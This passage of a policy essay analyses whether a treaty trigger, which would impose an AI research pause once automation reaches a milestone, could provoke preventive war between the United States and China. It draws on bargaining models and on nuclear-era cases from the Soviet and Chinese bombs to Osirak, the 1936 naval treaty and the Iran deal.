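The most direct objection to a trigger is that it shows the rival when to attack. Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, model a state trying to build nuclear weapons while another state observes its progress imperfectly. Without a deal, the observing state waits until the weapons seem imminent and then attacks. A trigger would replace that uncertain judgment with an official, dated finding. Krainin's result that a power shift may cause war only after a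 delay suggests the same danger, because a rival might wait for years if it knew it would be warned.

The rival will be looking for a moment to attack even without a trigger. It will then rely on whatever its spies can find, and sometimes they will be wrong. Bas and Coe find that, in their model, mistaken preventive wars can happen and nuclear programmes can succeed before anyone notices. A reliable trigger would make both less common.

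This reply is convincing for a rival that was going to attack on weak evidence, but less so for one that would have stayed unsure and done nothing. A public announcement could also put the rival's leaders under pressure. A president who privately doubts an intelligence report can put it aside, but would find it harder to ignore a public declaration by joint inspectors.

In Bas and Coe's model, the watching state attacks when there is no deal, and a triggered agreement is supposed to be such a deal. So the objection applies mainly to a trigger that only gives the rival information. If the trigger also starts a pause that cuts Δ far enough, the rival has no reason to use its last chance to attack.

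### Enforcing a standard instead of striking without one

Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection as Kreps, thinks threatening a state for breaking safety standards differs from attacking it out of fear, though he admits the line between them may seem fine. The threat enforces well-defined standards that the states have agreed on, while the attack happens partly because no such standards exist.

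A state threatened under a known rule can avoid attack by obeying the rule, whereas a state whose rival simply fears it may not know what would be enough to prevent one. With an agreement, the rival also knows what to ask for, and other countries can judge whether it was justified.

But the leading state would break a triggered agreement only if it carried on after crossing the research milestone. Under the invented clause in the last section, it would have seven days to stop its large training runs. Brundage's argument therefore gives the rival a reason to wait and see whether the leading state complies, rather than attack when the trigger fires.

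If the rival suspected cheating after the wait, inspectors might need six more days to get access under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, bringing the total to 13 days. At ten times the old pace, a cheating company could do more than four months' worth of work in that time. A rival that feared this might bomb before accusing the leading state of cheating.

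A written rule also makes it easier for a government to justify an attack it wanted to carry out anyway. The justification would probably affect the target government's decision about whether to retaliate, but only if that government accepted that it had broken the rule.

### Signing before anyone knows who will lead

States may find it easier to accept limits on the winner of an AI race before they know who will win. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) shows why with a model of companies that promise to share their gains if they win a race to develop transformative AI. The model builds on an earlier one in which competitors choose how much care to take, and a winner that took too little may cause a disaster.

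Averaged over all the possible levels of ability, each of n competitors has the same chance of winning. Its expected payoff is then

(1/n) × S + ((n − 1)/n) × (1 − e) × S

where S is the chance of avoiding disaster and e measures how much a competitor minds losing to someone else. With two competitors and e = 0.5, this comes to 0.75 × S. Before they know their abilities, both would therefore gain from any rule that made S larger. Once one of them knows it is ahead, it may care more about protecting its lead.

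The United States and China already know a good deal about their positions. American companies have the best public models and far more computing power. This knowledge affects whether each state would sign an agreement. Suppose that under an agreement, whichever state ended up leading would lose 0.15 of each year's payout and the other would gain 0.25. The total is positive because the agreement makes war less likely. A state would then expect to gain from signing only if it put its own chance of leading below 62.5%. Some American officials would surely put the American chance higher than that.

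Still, a government may be ahead today without knowing who will automate research first, how long the lead will last, or whether China will steal the crucial model. That uncertainty is useful to negotiators, but it will shrink each year. Negotiators who want to use this argument should sign an agreement well before the milestone, and preferably before anyone can predict which company will reach it.

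### Sprinting to the line, or stopping just below it

A trigger also changes what both states do before it fires. If they expect a halt that freezes everyone's position, they have a reason to get as far as possible beforehand. Suppose one state hurries and gains an extra month of progress. Without a halt, the other could start to respond immediately. If both halt for six months, the first keeps its advantage throughout, and perhaps uses the models it already has to make money or improve its weapons.

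A state that sprints may also cut corners on safety. Rendall and colleagues warn that racing would hinder public debate about risk by encouraging secrecy, and would make it harder for competing countries to cooperate on safety research. Both the debate and the cooperation would be useful to have in place by the time the trigger is met.

A rival that is behind could be the more reckless one. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) studied how people behave in a simplified race in which unsafe development is faster. Participants who were behind were more likely to choose it. They also responded to their opponent's earlier moves, so one unsafe move could lead to another. The participants were not governments, but the result is a reason to worry about a milestone that officially confirms who is behind. Patell and Guest similarly mention that foreign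 governments might develop and deploy AI more recklessly to keep pace with the United States.

The leading state could also choose to stop just below the trigger. If the milestone were half of all research, the state might keep AI's share at 49% while it stockpiled chips and perfected automated researchers that it didn't yet use. It could then go from 49% to almost full automation within days, and the trigger wouldn't be met until that jump began. This would be worse for the rival than a steady rise, because there would be hardly any time between the warning and the shift. A state can tell how far it can safely go when the trigger is precise, as with the red lines that Mueller discusses in the collection by Kreps and colleagues.

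A leading state that stays below the line serves the agreement's purpose if the milestone measures what the rival fears. If holding AI's share at 49% kept Δ small, the trigger would not need to fire. But if the share is only a rough sign of how strong the leading state could quickly become, the danger can grow while the share stays constant.

The rival can also cheat. If progress in either country can set off the trigger, a rival that wants to stop the leading state could cross the threshold itself, or pretend to. It would have to halt too, but a state that is losing might find that worthwhile.

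### Duties that begin when the leading state most wants to escape them

A state that promises to pause gives up nothing until the trigger is reached. At that point, the leading state is closest to the power it promised not to take, so it has the strongest reason to break its promise.

The example shows how good inspections would have to be. Start from p = 0.4, and suppose the pause limits the rise to 0.27, just enough to prevent an attack. Once the rise is complete, the leading state gets

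- 0.67 × 0.8 = 0.54 of each year's payout if it keeps to the pause
- 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 if it cheats and nobody notices
- 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 if inspectors catch it and the rival attacks before the shift

Cheating is then worthwhile if the chance of getting caught is below about 46%. Inspectors might be able to catch cheating more often than that, but the calculation depends on the rival being able to attack effectively once it finds out. If the leading state can finish the work before anyone acts on the inspectors' report, even perfect detection won't deter it.

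Katzke and Futerman are much less worried about enforcement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued in *TIME* in 2023 that countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" to protect a moratorium. Katzke and Futerman reply that rational governments would rarely need to be forced, because racing would be against their own interest.

A trigger might even strengthen Katzke and Futerman's argument. If inspectors announced that AI systems were doing most of the research, politicians might take the risk of losing control much more seriously. But the announcement would also show them that dominance was within reach. The argument works if their fear of losing control grows faster than their temptation to seek dominance, which nobody can guarantee in advance. A government that thinks the risk is small, or that its rival is cheating, will still want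 to continue the research.

The rival may also be tempted to cheat during the pause, since it can catch up by working in secret while the leading state has stopped. Some catching up would make war less likely by reducing Δ. But the leading state did not agree to lose its lead, so it might leave the agreement if it suspected the rival of cheating. Inspections therefore have to cover the rival as thoroughly as the leading state, even though the rival is less likely to set off the trigger.

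### False alarms

According to *International Agreements on AI Safety*, many researchers consider the evaluation of AI systems an immature science. A small change in the wording of a test question can noticeably change a model's score. Mistakes are therefore likely, and more frequent inspections make them more likely. If each test had a 1% chance of a false alarm, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 11% with monthly tests and 41% with weekly tests.

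An alarm is also harder to believe if real shifts are rare. Suppose a test is right 90% of the time whether or not a shift is coming, and the rival initially puts the chance of a shift at 10%. An alarm raises that estimate, q, only to 0.5. Half of such alarms would be false, so a rival that ignored the starting odds could easily overreact.

The accused state could try to resolve the doubt by letting inspectors see everything. Jelnov et al. (2017) study a similar case, in which a state receives a sometimes mistaken report that another state has a bomb and must decide whether to attack. The other state could open its facilities, but it is uncertain how much doing so would harm it. Some governments have secrets to protect that are unrelated to a bomb. Before the 2003 war, many people in Iraq's own ruling circle believed that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction, and revealing that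 he had none would have weakened him at home.

An innocent state that refuses inspection can provoke an attack after a false alarm. Suppose the alarm leaves q, the rival's estimate of the probability that the state is guilty, at 0.45, just below the threshold for attack. A guilty state would always refuse inspection, and an innocent one would refuse 40% of the time to protect its trade secrets. After a refusal, q rises to 0.67 and the rival attacks. Inspections that both sides already treated as routine would reduce this danger, because an innocent state would have less reason to refuse.

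Defenders of a trigger can fairly argue that governments have false alarms without one, and that an agreement at least provides a way to correct them. Joint inspectors can repeat a test, ask for records and withdraw a finding. A spy agency may find it harder to correct a mistake once it has convinced its president. But this works only if the agreement leaves time to reconsider.

Automating the military response to a trigger would be a mistake. Brundage warns of a "flash war", in which automated systems react to each other so fast that the fighting escalates before anyone can stop it. Automatically pausing a training run is much safer, because a company can restart it if the alarm was false.

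### Mutual fear after the trigger fires

In the scenario so far, the leading state waits passively to see whether the rival attacks. In practice, it would know that the rival now had the strongest possible reason to attack. It would probably protect its data centres, move copies of its models and put its armed forces on alert. It might also consider a cyberattack to disable the rival's missiles before launch. The rival would see some of these preparations and could not be sure that they were defensive.

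The danger of preemptive war then comes on top of the danger of preventive war. Adding the rival's belief to the earlier condition for both dangers together, in Powell's notation, gives

(qΔ + 2f)(1 − d) > d

At d = 0.2, the states therefore fight if qΔ plus the first-strike gap, 2f, exceeds 0.25. Before the trigger fires, qΔ is 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, so the states can tolerate a first-strike gap of up to 0.225. Suppose the trigger fires and the leading state agrees to a pause that cuts Δ to 0.2. The pause is enough to prevent a purely preventive war, but qΔ is now 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, so the states can tolerate a first-strike gap of only 0.07.

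A pause that seems sufficient can fail because both armies are on alert. To allow for a first-strike gap of 0.15, the pause would have to cut Δ to about 0.11 instead of 0.28.

Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks a premeditated nuclear first strike is unlikely even if AI improves its chances of success. He sees more risk in an intense crisis where each side fears that the other will strike first, and the best remedy he can suggest is making nuclear forces harder to destroy. If a trigger fired, it could produce such a crisis on a date that neither government chose. The two militaries could agree beforehand which alert measures to avoid, and could keep a communication channel open during the pause. These steps would take few resources, though each side would be somewhat less ready if the other attacked anyway.

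### How to design a safer trigger

A trigger is less dangerous if it fires early, while q and Δ are still fairly low. With d = 0.2, a rival holds back as long as q × Δ stays below 0.25. This gives the largest rise that it will tolerate at each level of belief:

| Rival's belief after the trigger fires | Largest rise in p it will tolerate | Share of a 0.5 rise that the leading state must give up |
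|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | none |
| 0.6 | 0.42 | 17% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 0.28 | 44% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 50% |

An early trigger that only raises q to 0.6 therefore requires a much smaller concession than a late one that raises it to 0.9. It also gives the governments more time. But it produces more false alarms, and each one forces companies to delay useful products. The milestone also has to be updated as the technology changes. Heim and Koessler, two researchers cited in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, think thresholds for computing power may need revision every couple of months. Few treaties can be changed that quickly, so a technical body would need the authority to revise the thresholds, and politicians might not want to give it that much power.

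**Time to respond** helps both states avoid acting on a mistake. Inspectors could require two independent positive tests before declaring the milestone reached. If each test had a 1% chance of a false alarm, both would be wrong only once in 10,000 cases. But a cheating company could exploit the delay, and a nervous rival might fear losing its chance to attack. A short, automatic hold on large training runs after the first positive test would remove much of both risks. Companies would lose some time and money to false alarms, and governments would need to check that the runs had stopped.

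Brundage argues that rules are more credible if each of several responses has its own clearly specified trigger. The first trigger might bring more frequent inspections, the next a limit on how many chips may be used for AI research, and the last a full halt. Punishments for breaking the rules could rise in the same way, from trade penalties to force in extreme cases. A government is more likely to carry out a small penalty than a huge one, and the rival can see whether the leading state obeys before the stakes are at their highest.

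Graduated steps don't remove the problem, though. If q will eventually reach 0.9, it will pass 0.5 on the way, and a patient rival cares about the whole expected rise rather than the next step. The agreement therefore has to limit the rise by at least as much as the table requires before suspicion reaches each level. More steps also mean more definitions to argue about and more thresholds that a state can stop just short of.

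Limits on the rate of progress would make both sprinting and hoarding less useful. If each state could increase the computing power it used for automated research by at most 10% a month, doubling that power would take more than seven months, however many chips the state had in storage. A state that stayed just below the milestone couldn't jump far past it in a week, and inspectors would have time to notice if it tried.

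Such a limit would also slow down medical research and other valuable work that used the same systems. It would be hard to enforce without knowing what the chips were doing, and better algorithms could still speed up progress on the same hardware. For very patient states, the agreement would have to limit how far p could eventually rise, not just how fast, which is a much bigger concession for the leading state.

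The most effective change would be to put many of the duties into force before the trigger fires. If the states already registered their chips, admitted inspectors and told each other about major new capabilities, the trigger would be less of a surprise and cheating would be harder. If limits already in force kept Δ to 0.25 or less, the rival would have no reason to start a preventive war even if it were certain the shift was coming. The trigger could then tighten the existing rules, and preventing war would not depend on it alone.

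Brundage suggests that states could account for how they use most of their computing power and reduce the unexplained remainder, which he calls "dark compute", to an acceptable level. That would make it more reassuring when a trigger has not fired. Governments can't leave this work until the milestone is near, because past arms control agreements that relied on inspections took years of research and negotiation.

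These early duties have serious drawbacks. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, political scientists writing in the same collection, argue that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian uses look almost the same, so inspections have to be intrusive, and intrusive inspections may reveal military weaknesses and industrial secrets. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* accepts similar drawbacks for its much stricter treaty, which it predicts would give up beneficial AI capabilities, end the American technological lead, create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, and hurt industry and financial markets. An agreement limited to inspections and moderate caps would have smaller drawbacks, but it would lose part of a trigger's appeal to politicians, which is that they can sign now and put off the burdens until later.

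The leading state has a few other options, but none can replace these conditions. It could conceal its progress to avoid alarming its rival, but one leak would then leave the frightened rival with only suspicion to go on. It could pay the rival, for instance with a share of its AI revenue for as long as the rival kept the peace, but the rival would have to trust it to keep paying after the shift. It could arrange to suffer serious consequences if it broke a promise, but Patell and Guest warn that an aggressive state could pretend to be restrained until it was strong enough to bear them.

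## What nuclear crises and earlier treaty triggers show

Several states since 1945 have faced the rival's decision. They watched an adversary approach a nuclear weapon, expected to lose power once the adversary had one, and had to decide whether to attack first. The state considering an attack was usually the stronger one, trying to stop a weaker one from catching up, which is not how most people picture an AI race.

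### The United States and the Soviet bomb

From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic weapons, and its planners knew this wouldn't last. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes how some of them wanted to act first. In January 1947 General Albert Wedemeyer, the Army's director of plans and operations, warned that the Soviet Union would have the bomb within a few years and could then inflict a catastrophic defeat by surprise. Later that year, the board that had evaluated the Bikini bomb tests recommended that the United States be ready to strike before an enemy could do serious damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff bracketed the paragraphs containing this recommendation for President Truman and didn't argue against them.

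Truman never adopted the idea of preventive war. Gentile attributes this to the American ideal of not throwing the first punch and to uncertainty about what would justify an attack. The Air Force removed General Orvil Anderson, the head of the Air War College, when he argued publicly for preventive war in 1950.

The military case for preventive war was weak too. A 1949 study for the Joint Chiefs estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry and might only make the population more willing to fight. Air Force documents from April 1950 show commanders worrying that they didn't know where the key Soviet nuclear sites were (Burr 2007). Their chief of staff wondered what good it would do to destroy Russian industry if the Soviet army overran Europe anyway.

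The same month, officials set out the expected shift in the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a review of American strategy. They thought the Soviet Union would be able to deliver a devastating surprise atomic attack within four or five years. They also described something very close to a commitment problem, because they presumed that Soviet leaders would sign agreements only if they expected to gain more by cheating than the West could. An agreement on atomic weapons alone might leave the United States at war after giving up its most important weapon. The officials considered war as one of four options but chose to build up Western strength instead.

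A draft policy for the National Security Council (1954) ruled out war more explicitly. It accepted that only a mutual agreement or large-scale military action could stop the growth of Soviet nuclear forces, and rejected military action as unacceptable to the United States and its allies. It also predicted that both sides would soon be able to destroy each other, and that this might deter both. In the bargaining model, the Soviet bomb raised d as well as Soviet power, so there were more deals that both sides preferred to fighting.

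According to The American Prospect (1994), military and intelligence leaders briefed President Kennedy in July 1961 on a first strike against the Soviet Union, and some of them apparently thought American missile superiority might make one feasible in late 1963. But Burr recounts that after a 1963 briefing on simulated wars between the two countries, Kennedy concluded that "Preemption was not possible for us." The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) argues that no American president facing a real prospect of nuclear war has believed that dominance was achievable or safe.

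### China's programme, 1961 to 1969

Kennedy was more willing to consider attacking China, which was far weaker. An adviser recalled that Kennedy expected a Chinese nuclear test to be the worst event of the 1960s. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to trace how his government responded to that prospect.

American intelligence had photographs of some of China's important nuclear sites but misunderstood them. China was enriching uranium for its first bomb at a plant in Lanzhou, which the Americans had photographed in 1959, but analysts assumed the bomb would use plutonium. In August 1964, satellite images showed a test tower at Lop Nur, in western China. The CIA still predicted that the test would come after the end of the year, because it thought China had too little plutonium. China tested a uranium bomb on 16 October. A government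 that had planned to attack at the last moment before the test would probably have waited too long.

The options for attacking China's nuclear programme were unattractive. The Joint Chiefs' plan for conventional bombing needed so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack as well. Other officials considered dropping a 100-man sabotage team from Taiwan. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, compared the options in April 1964. He thought destroying the programme would remove India's immediate reason to build a bomb, and possibly Japan's. But the United States might not have found every site, and China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases and would probably rebuild underground. In his study, which the National Security Archive holds, Johnson estimated that an attack would delay China by perhaps four to five years at best.

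Johnson had already concluded that a Chinese bomb wouldn't change the real balance of power, since American forces could hit China and China couldn't hit back. This matters a great deal in the earlier formula for sabotage. Suppose an attack had an even chance of causing a delay of four and a half years, and a wider war would cost three years' payouts. If the bomb would cost the United States 0.32 of each year's payout, the attack would be worthwhile unless the chance of escalation was above 24%. If it would cost only 0.02, the limit would be 1.5%. (These numbers are illustrative, and leave out direct costs.)

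Some officials disagreed with Johnson. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, thought a summary of Johnson's work played down the political consequences. After China's nuclear test, an arms control official objected that losing two or three major cities would hurt the United States far more than it would hurt China.

On 15 September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson accepted his senior advisers' recommendation against an unprovoked attack on China's nuclear facilities by the United States alone. They left open the possibility of attacking during a war, or jointly with the Soviet Union, but the Soviet ambassador wasn't interested. Burr and Richelson think Johnson mainly wanted to avoid a war with China, and that an election a few weeks away made restraint more attractive. They don't know whether Kennedy would have made the same choice. China turned out to be a cautious nuclear power,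 and they conclude that an attack would have done far more harm than good.

Five years later, in August 1969, the Soviet Union threatened China's nuclear facilities after Soviet and Chinese troops had fought along their border. China by then had a small nuclear arsenal. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts this as a case in which a state seriously considered an attack, while Burr and Richelson aren't sure that Moscow meant it. The two governments opened border talks that autumn. The threat may have been an attempt to win the border dispute, so it is weaker evidence about preventive war than the American deliberations.

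### Israel's attack on Osirak

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have made several bombs and brought about another Holocaust, a prospect that would make almost any attack look worthwhile to a leader who believed in it.

The attack was also unusually easy. Fuhrmann points out that Osirak was the main chokepoint of the Iraqi programme, so Israel had to destroy only one site. Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with and was already at war with Iran, whose aircraft had slightly damaged the reactor in September 1980. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

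Israel knew where Iraq's Osirak reactor was, but not what Iraq would do with it. France had supplied the reactor for peaceful purposes, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had it under safeguards. Iraq built it in the open, presumably believing that its civilian purpose would protect it. This is a problem for the argument that states can deter visible projects before they start.

Israel attacked when it did because, it said, the reactor would start operating within months, and bombing it after that could spread radioactive material over Baghdad. American planners had the same worry about a suspected Chinese reactor, and in 1963 they tried to fly an infrared camera over it to see whether it was already running. In both cases, the start of operations would have been a visible milestone that ruled out an attack. An AI trigger that fires just before the leading state can block an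 attack would create the same pressure to attack while it is still possible.

Researchers still disagree about whether Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor helped. It destroyed the reactor, but Iraq then pursued uranium enrichment at secret sites, some of which the United States didn't know about when it bombed the country in 1991.

### What predicts an attack

These well-known cases may not be typical. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) tried to collect every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. Serious consideration included a leader authorising a strike that never happened, a state asking another country for help, or a cabinet member privately arguing for an attack.

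In a later survey, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941, several of them repeated raids on the same site, and about ten other pairs of states in which one considered an attack but did not carry it out. India came close to bombing a Pakistani enrichment plant in the 1980s, and the Soviet Union asked for American help in attacking a South African one in the 1970s. Most of the attacks took place during existing wars. Fuhrmann identifies only two surprise attacks outside a war, both by Israel, on Osirak and on a Syrian reactor in 2007.

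An attack, or serious consideration of one, was more likely when the two states had a history of violent conflict, when the state with the nuclear programme had a highly autocratic government, and when the two states' foreign policy interests diverged. Fox and colleagues reran the analysis in 2020 with Fuhrmann and Kreps's data and code and got the same estimate for violent conflict, which confirms the calculation but doesn't test the choice of cases.

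Sobek, Foster and Robison studied military conflict more broadly and also found that nuclear programmes are dangerous before they are complete. A programme takes years, which gives opponents time and a reason to settle old disputes by force.

Fuhrmann and Kreps found no sign that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation deterred attackers. That seems inconsistent with the US decision not to attack China's nuclear program in 1964, and with President George W. Bush's refusal to bomb the Syrian reactor because he feared "severe blowback". Part of the explanation may be that they also counted cases where a government seriously considered an attack, which would include governments that decided against it because the consequences would be too severe.

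The United States and China fought each other in Korea and have very different foreign policy interests, so either would have some of the characteristics that predict an attack. China's autocratic government raises the predicted risk of an attack if China is the leading state, but not if the United States is. But the study only covers targets without nuclear weapons, so it can't be used to estimate how likely an attack on either country would be.

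### A naval treaty with an escape clause

Diplomats have also written triggers into treaties. In March 1936 Britain, France and the United States signed the Second London Naval Treaty, which limited battleships to 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns. Japan had walked out of the talks. The signatories didn't want to be limited to smaller ships than Japan's, so they agreed in advance on how the limits could loosen. The gun limit would rise to 16 inches if Japan didn't accept the lower one by April 1937. Under a second provision, the escalator clause, a signatory could exceed the limits if an outside state did, but it first had to tell the others what it planned and why.

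Japan refused the gun limit, so the first trigger took effect on schedule. The United States gave its next battleships 16-inch guns. Britain had planned on the limit holding and had already designed its own around 14-inch guns. It kept that design to avoid delay, which left its ships with smaller guns than the American ones.

In February 1938 the three governments asked Japan to confirm that it wasn't building ships above 35,000 tons. When Japan declined to answer, they took this as sufficient evidence that it was, invoked the escalator clause on 31 March, and agreed on a new limit of 45,000 tons in June. They were right, since Japan had begun building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons, the previous November. But they had no inspectors, and a state with nothing to hide might also have refused to answer.

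The clause helped the three signatories move to a new common limit instead of abandoning limits. It didn't restrain Japan, but it didn't cause Japan to build larger ships either, because design work on the *Yamato* began before the treaty existed. It also failed to catch hidden cheating. Germany had accepted the 35,000-ton limit in a separate agreement with Britain, but built the *Bismarck* several thousand tons over it while declaring that the ship complied. The outbreak of war in 1939 made the limits irrelevant.

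The escalator clause released its members from restraint when a competitor went ahead, while a triggered AI agreement would impose restraint at that point. The clause was much easier to carry out because everyone involved wanted to do what it allowed. Anthropic reasoned similarly when it dropped its pause commitments. A triggered agreement between the United States and China would probably need a similar escape clause in case a third country raced ahead, and that clause might be more reliable than the pause.

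### The Iran deal and its snapback

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a trigger that tightened the rules. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and to stockpile no more than 300 kilograms of it. Weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90%. These limits lengthened Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, from two or three months to about a year. In return, other countries lifted sanctions.

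Under the Iran nuclear deal, if a party reported a serious violation, UN sanctions would "snap back" after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China couldn't block the sanctions' return. This was a clever way to settle who declares that a trigger has been met, because one party could do it without the others' agreement.

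But the snapback restrained only one side. In May 2018 the United States left the deal and restored its own sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits. Iran had no comparable way to punish the United States and could only stop complying itself, which it began doing in 2019. When the United States tried to use the snapback in 2020, most Security Council members said it had given up that right by leaving the deal.

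Britain, France and Germany waited until 28 August 2025 to start the snapback process. By then Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and the right to use the snapback was due to expire on 18 October. The three governments offered to delay the return of sanctions if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 9 September Iran agreed with the IAEA on a way to resume inspections, but the Europeans didn't think this was enough, and sanctions returned at the end of the month. Iran then declared the inspection agreement void.

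The threat of sanctions had produced a small concession, which the Europeans lost when they carried out the threat. The expiry date also forced them to choose between acting and losing their leverage, much as a declining state must. A triggered AI agreement with a fixed end date could create the same problem, unless the parties could extend it easily.

### Did Iran's nuclear milestones cause the attacks?

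After the deal began to break down, anyone could follow Iran's progress through the IAEA's reports. The increases often came soon after hostile acts:

| Date | Enrichment level | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | About 4.5% | American withdrawal and new sanctions |
| January 2021 | 20% | Assassination of a leading nuclear scientist |
| April 2021 | 60% | Sabotage of the Natanz enrichment plant |

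Iran then kept its enrichment level at 60% for four years. Most of the work of reaching 90% was already done, so Iran's position resembled that of a leading state that holds AI's share of research at 49%. Iran's growing stockpile increased the danger even though the enrichment level didn't change. By 2024 American officials put the breakout time at one or two weeks.

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The day before Israel attacked, the IAEA's board had formally declared Iran in breach of its inspection obligations. President Trump's 60-day deadline for negotiations had also just expired. Taken alone, these dates might suggest that the IAEA's finding set off a preventive attack.

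The milestones don't explain the timing very well, though. Iran's breakout time had been a matter of weeks for about three years without provoking a full-scale attack. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said he had ordered preparations in November 2024, seven months before the IAEA's finding. Israel had recently damaged Iran's air defences and badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's most powerful ally. An attack had therefore become much less dangerous for Israel, which in the model means that d had just fallen while Δ was already large.

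Israel also claimed to have new evidence that Iran was working on a weapon, and said it feared Iran's growing stock of ballistic missiles. American intelligence agencies had judged in March 2025 that Iran was not building a bomb. Breakout time couldn't settle this disagreement, because it measures how quickly a state could produce material for a bomb, not whether it has decided to do so. The public markers probably helped persuade Israeli and American leaders that an attack was necessary, and the IAEA's finding made one easier to justify, but the falling risk of attacking better explains its timing.

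The attack also left governments guessing about Iran's nuclear program, where before they had argued over reliable measurements. American estimates of how long it delayed the program ranged from a few months to two years, and inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further.

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again. Inspectors hadn't regained access to the stockpile, so no new public measurement of it can have prompted the war. Uncertainty about the stockpile may have contributed, as in the model of hidden projects and in Iraq in 2003. But the nuclear programme was only one motive. Trump had threatened force in January over the killing of protesters, and when the bombing began he urged Iranians to take over their government. These aims suggest that the governments also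 had goals that didn't depend on a shift in power.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Most of these governments had years to decide. Mao authorised China's programme in January 1955, and the first test came almost ten years later. American officials had time to commission a study, change their minds after reading it, and approach Moscow several times. If automated AI research produced a comparable shift within months, a government might have to act on its first impression, which in Kennedy's case was much more alarming than the later analysis.

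Nuclear programmes also depend on large, specialised facilities, yet American analysts misread Lanzhou and Lop Nur. Data centres are visible too, but they have many ordinary uses and, unlike a reactor, a model can be copied to another site.

The states that were actually attacked almost never had nuclear weapons. The only exception in Fuhrmann's survey is Israel, whose Dimona reactor Iraq fired missiles at and missed during the 1991 war. American leaders rejected war with the Soviet Union, and the Soviet Union didn't carry out its threat against China. This is the most encouraging part of the record for the United States and China, which can both retaliate. It is less encouraging about cyberattacks and covert sabotage, which Iran suffered repeatedly without a full-scale war.

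The direction of the shift was also different, because the United States in the 1940s and Israel in 1981 wanted to keep an advantage they already had. According to Burdette and Demelash, that is also the likelier motive for a war over AI. The historical record is therefore better evidence of what a leading state might do to a rival that is catching up than of what a rival might do to a leading state that is pulling away. A rival that is falling behind would be attacking a stronger opponent, as Japan did in 1941, and no weaker state in the nuclear cases succeeded in stopping a stronger one's programme.
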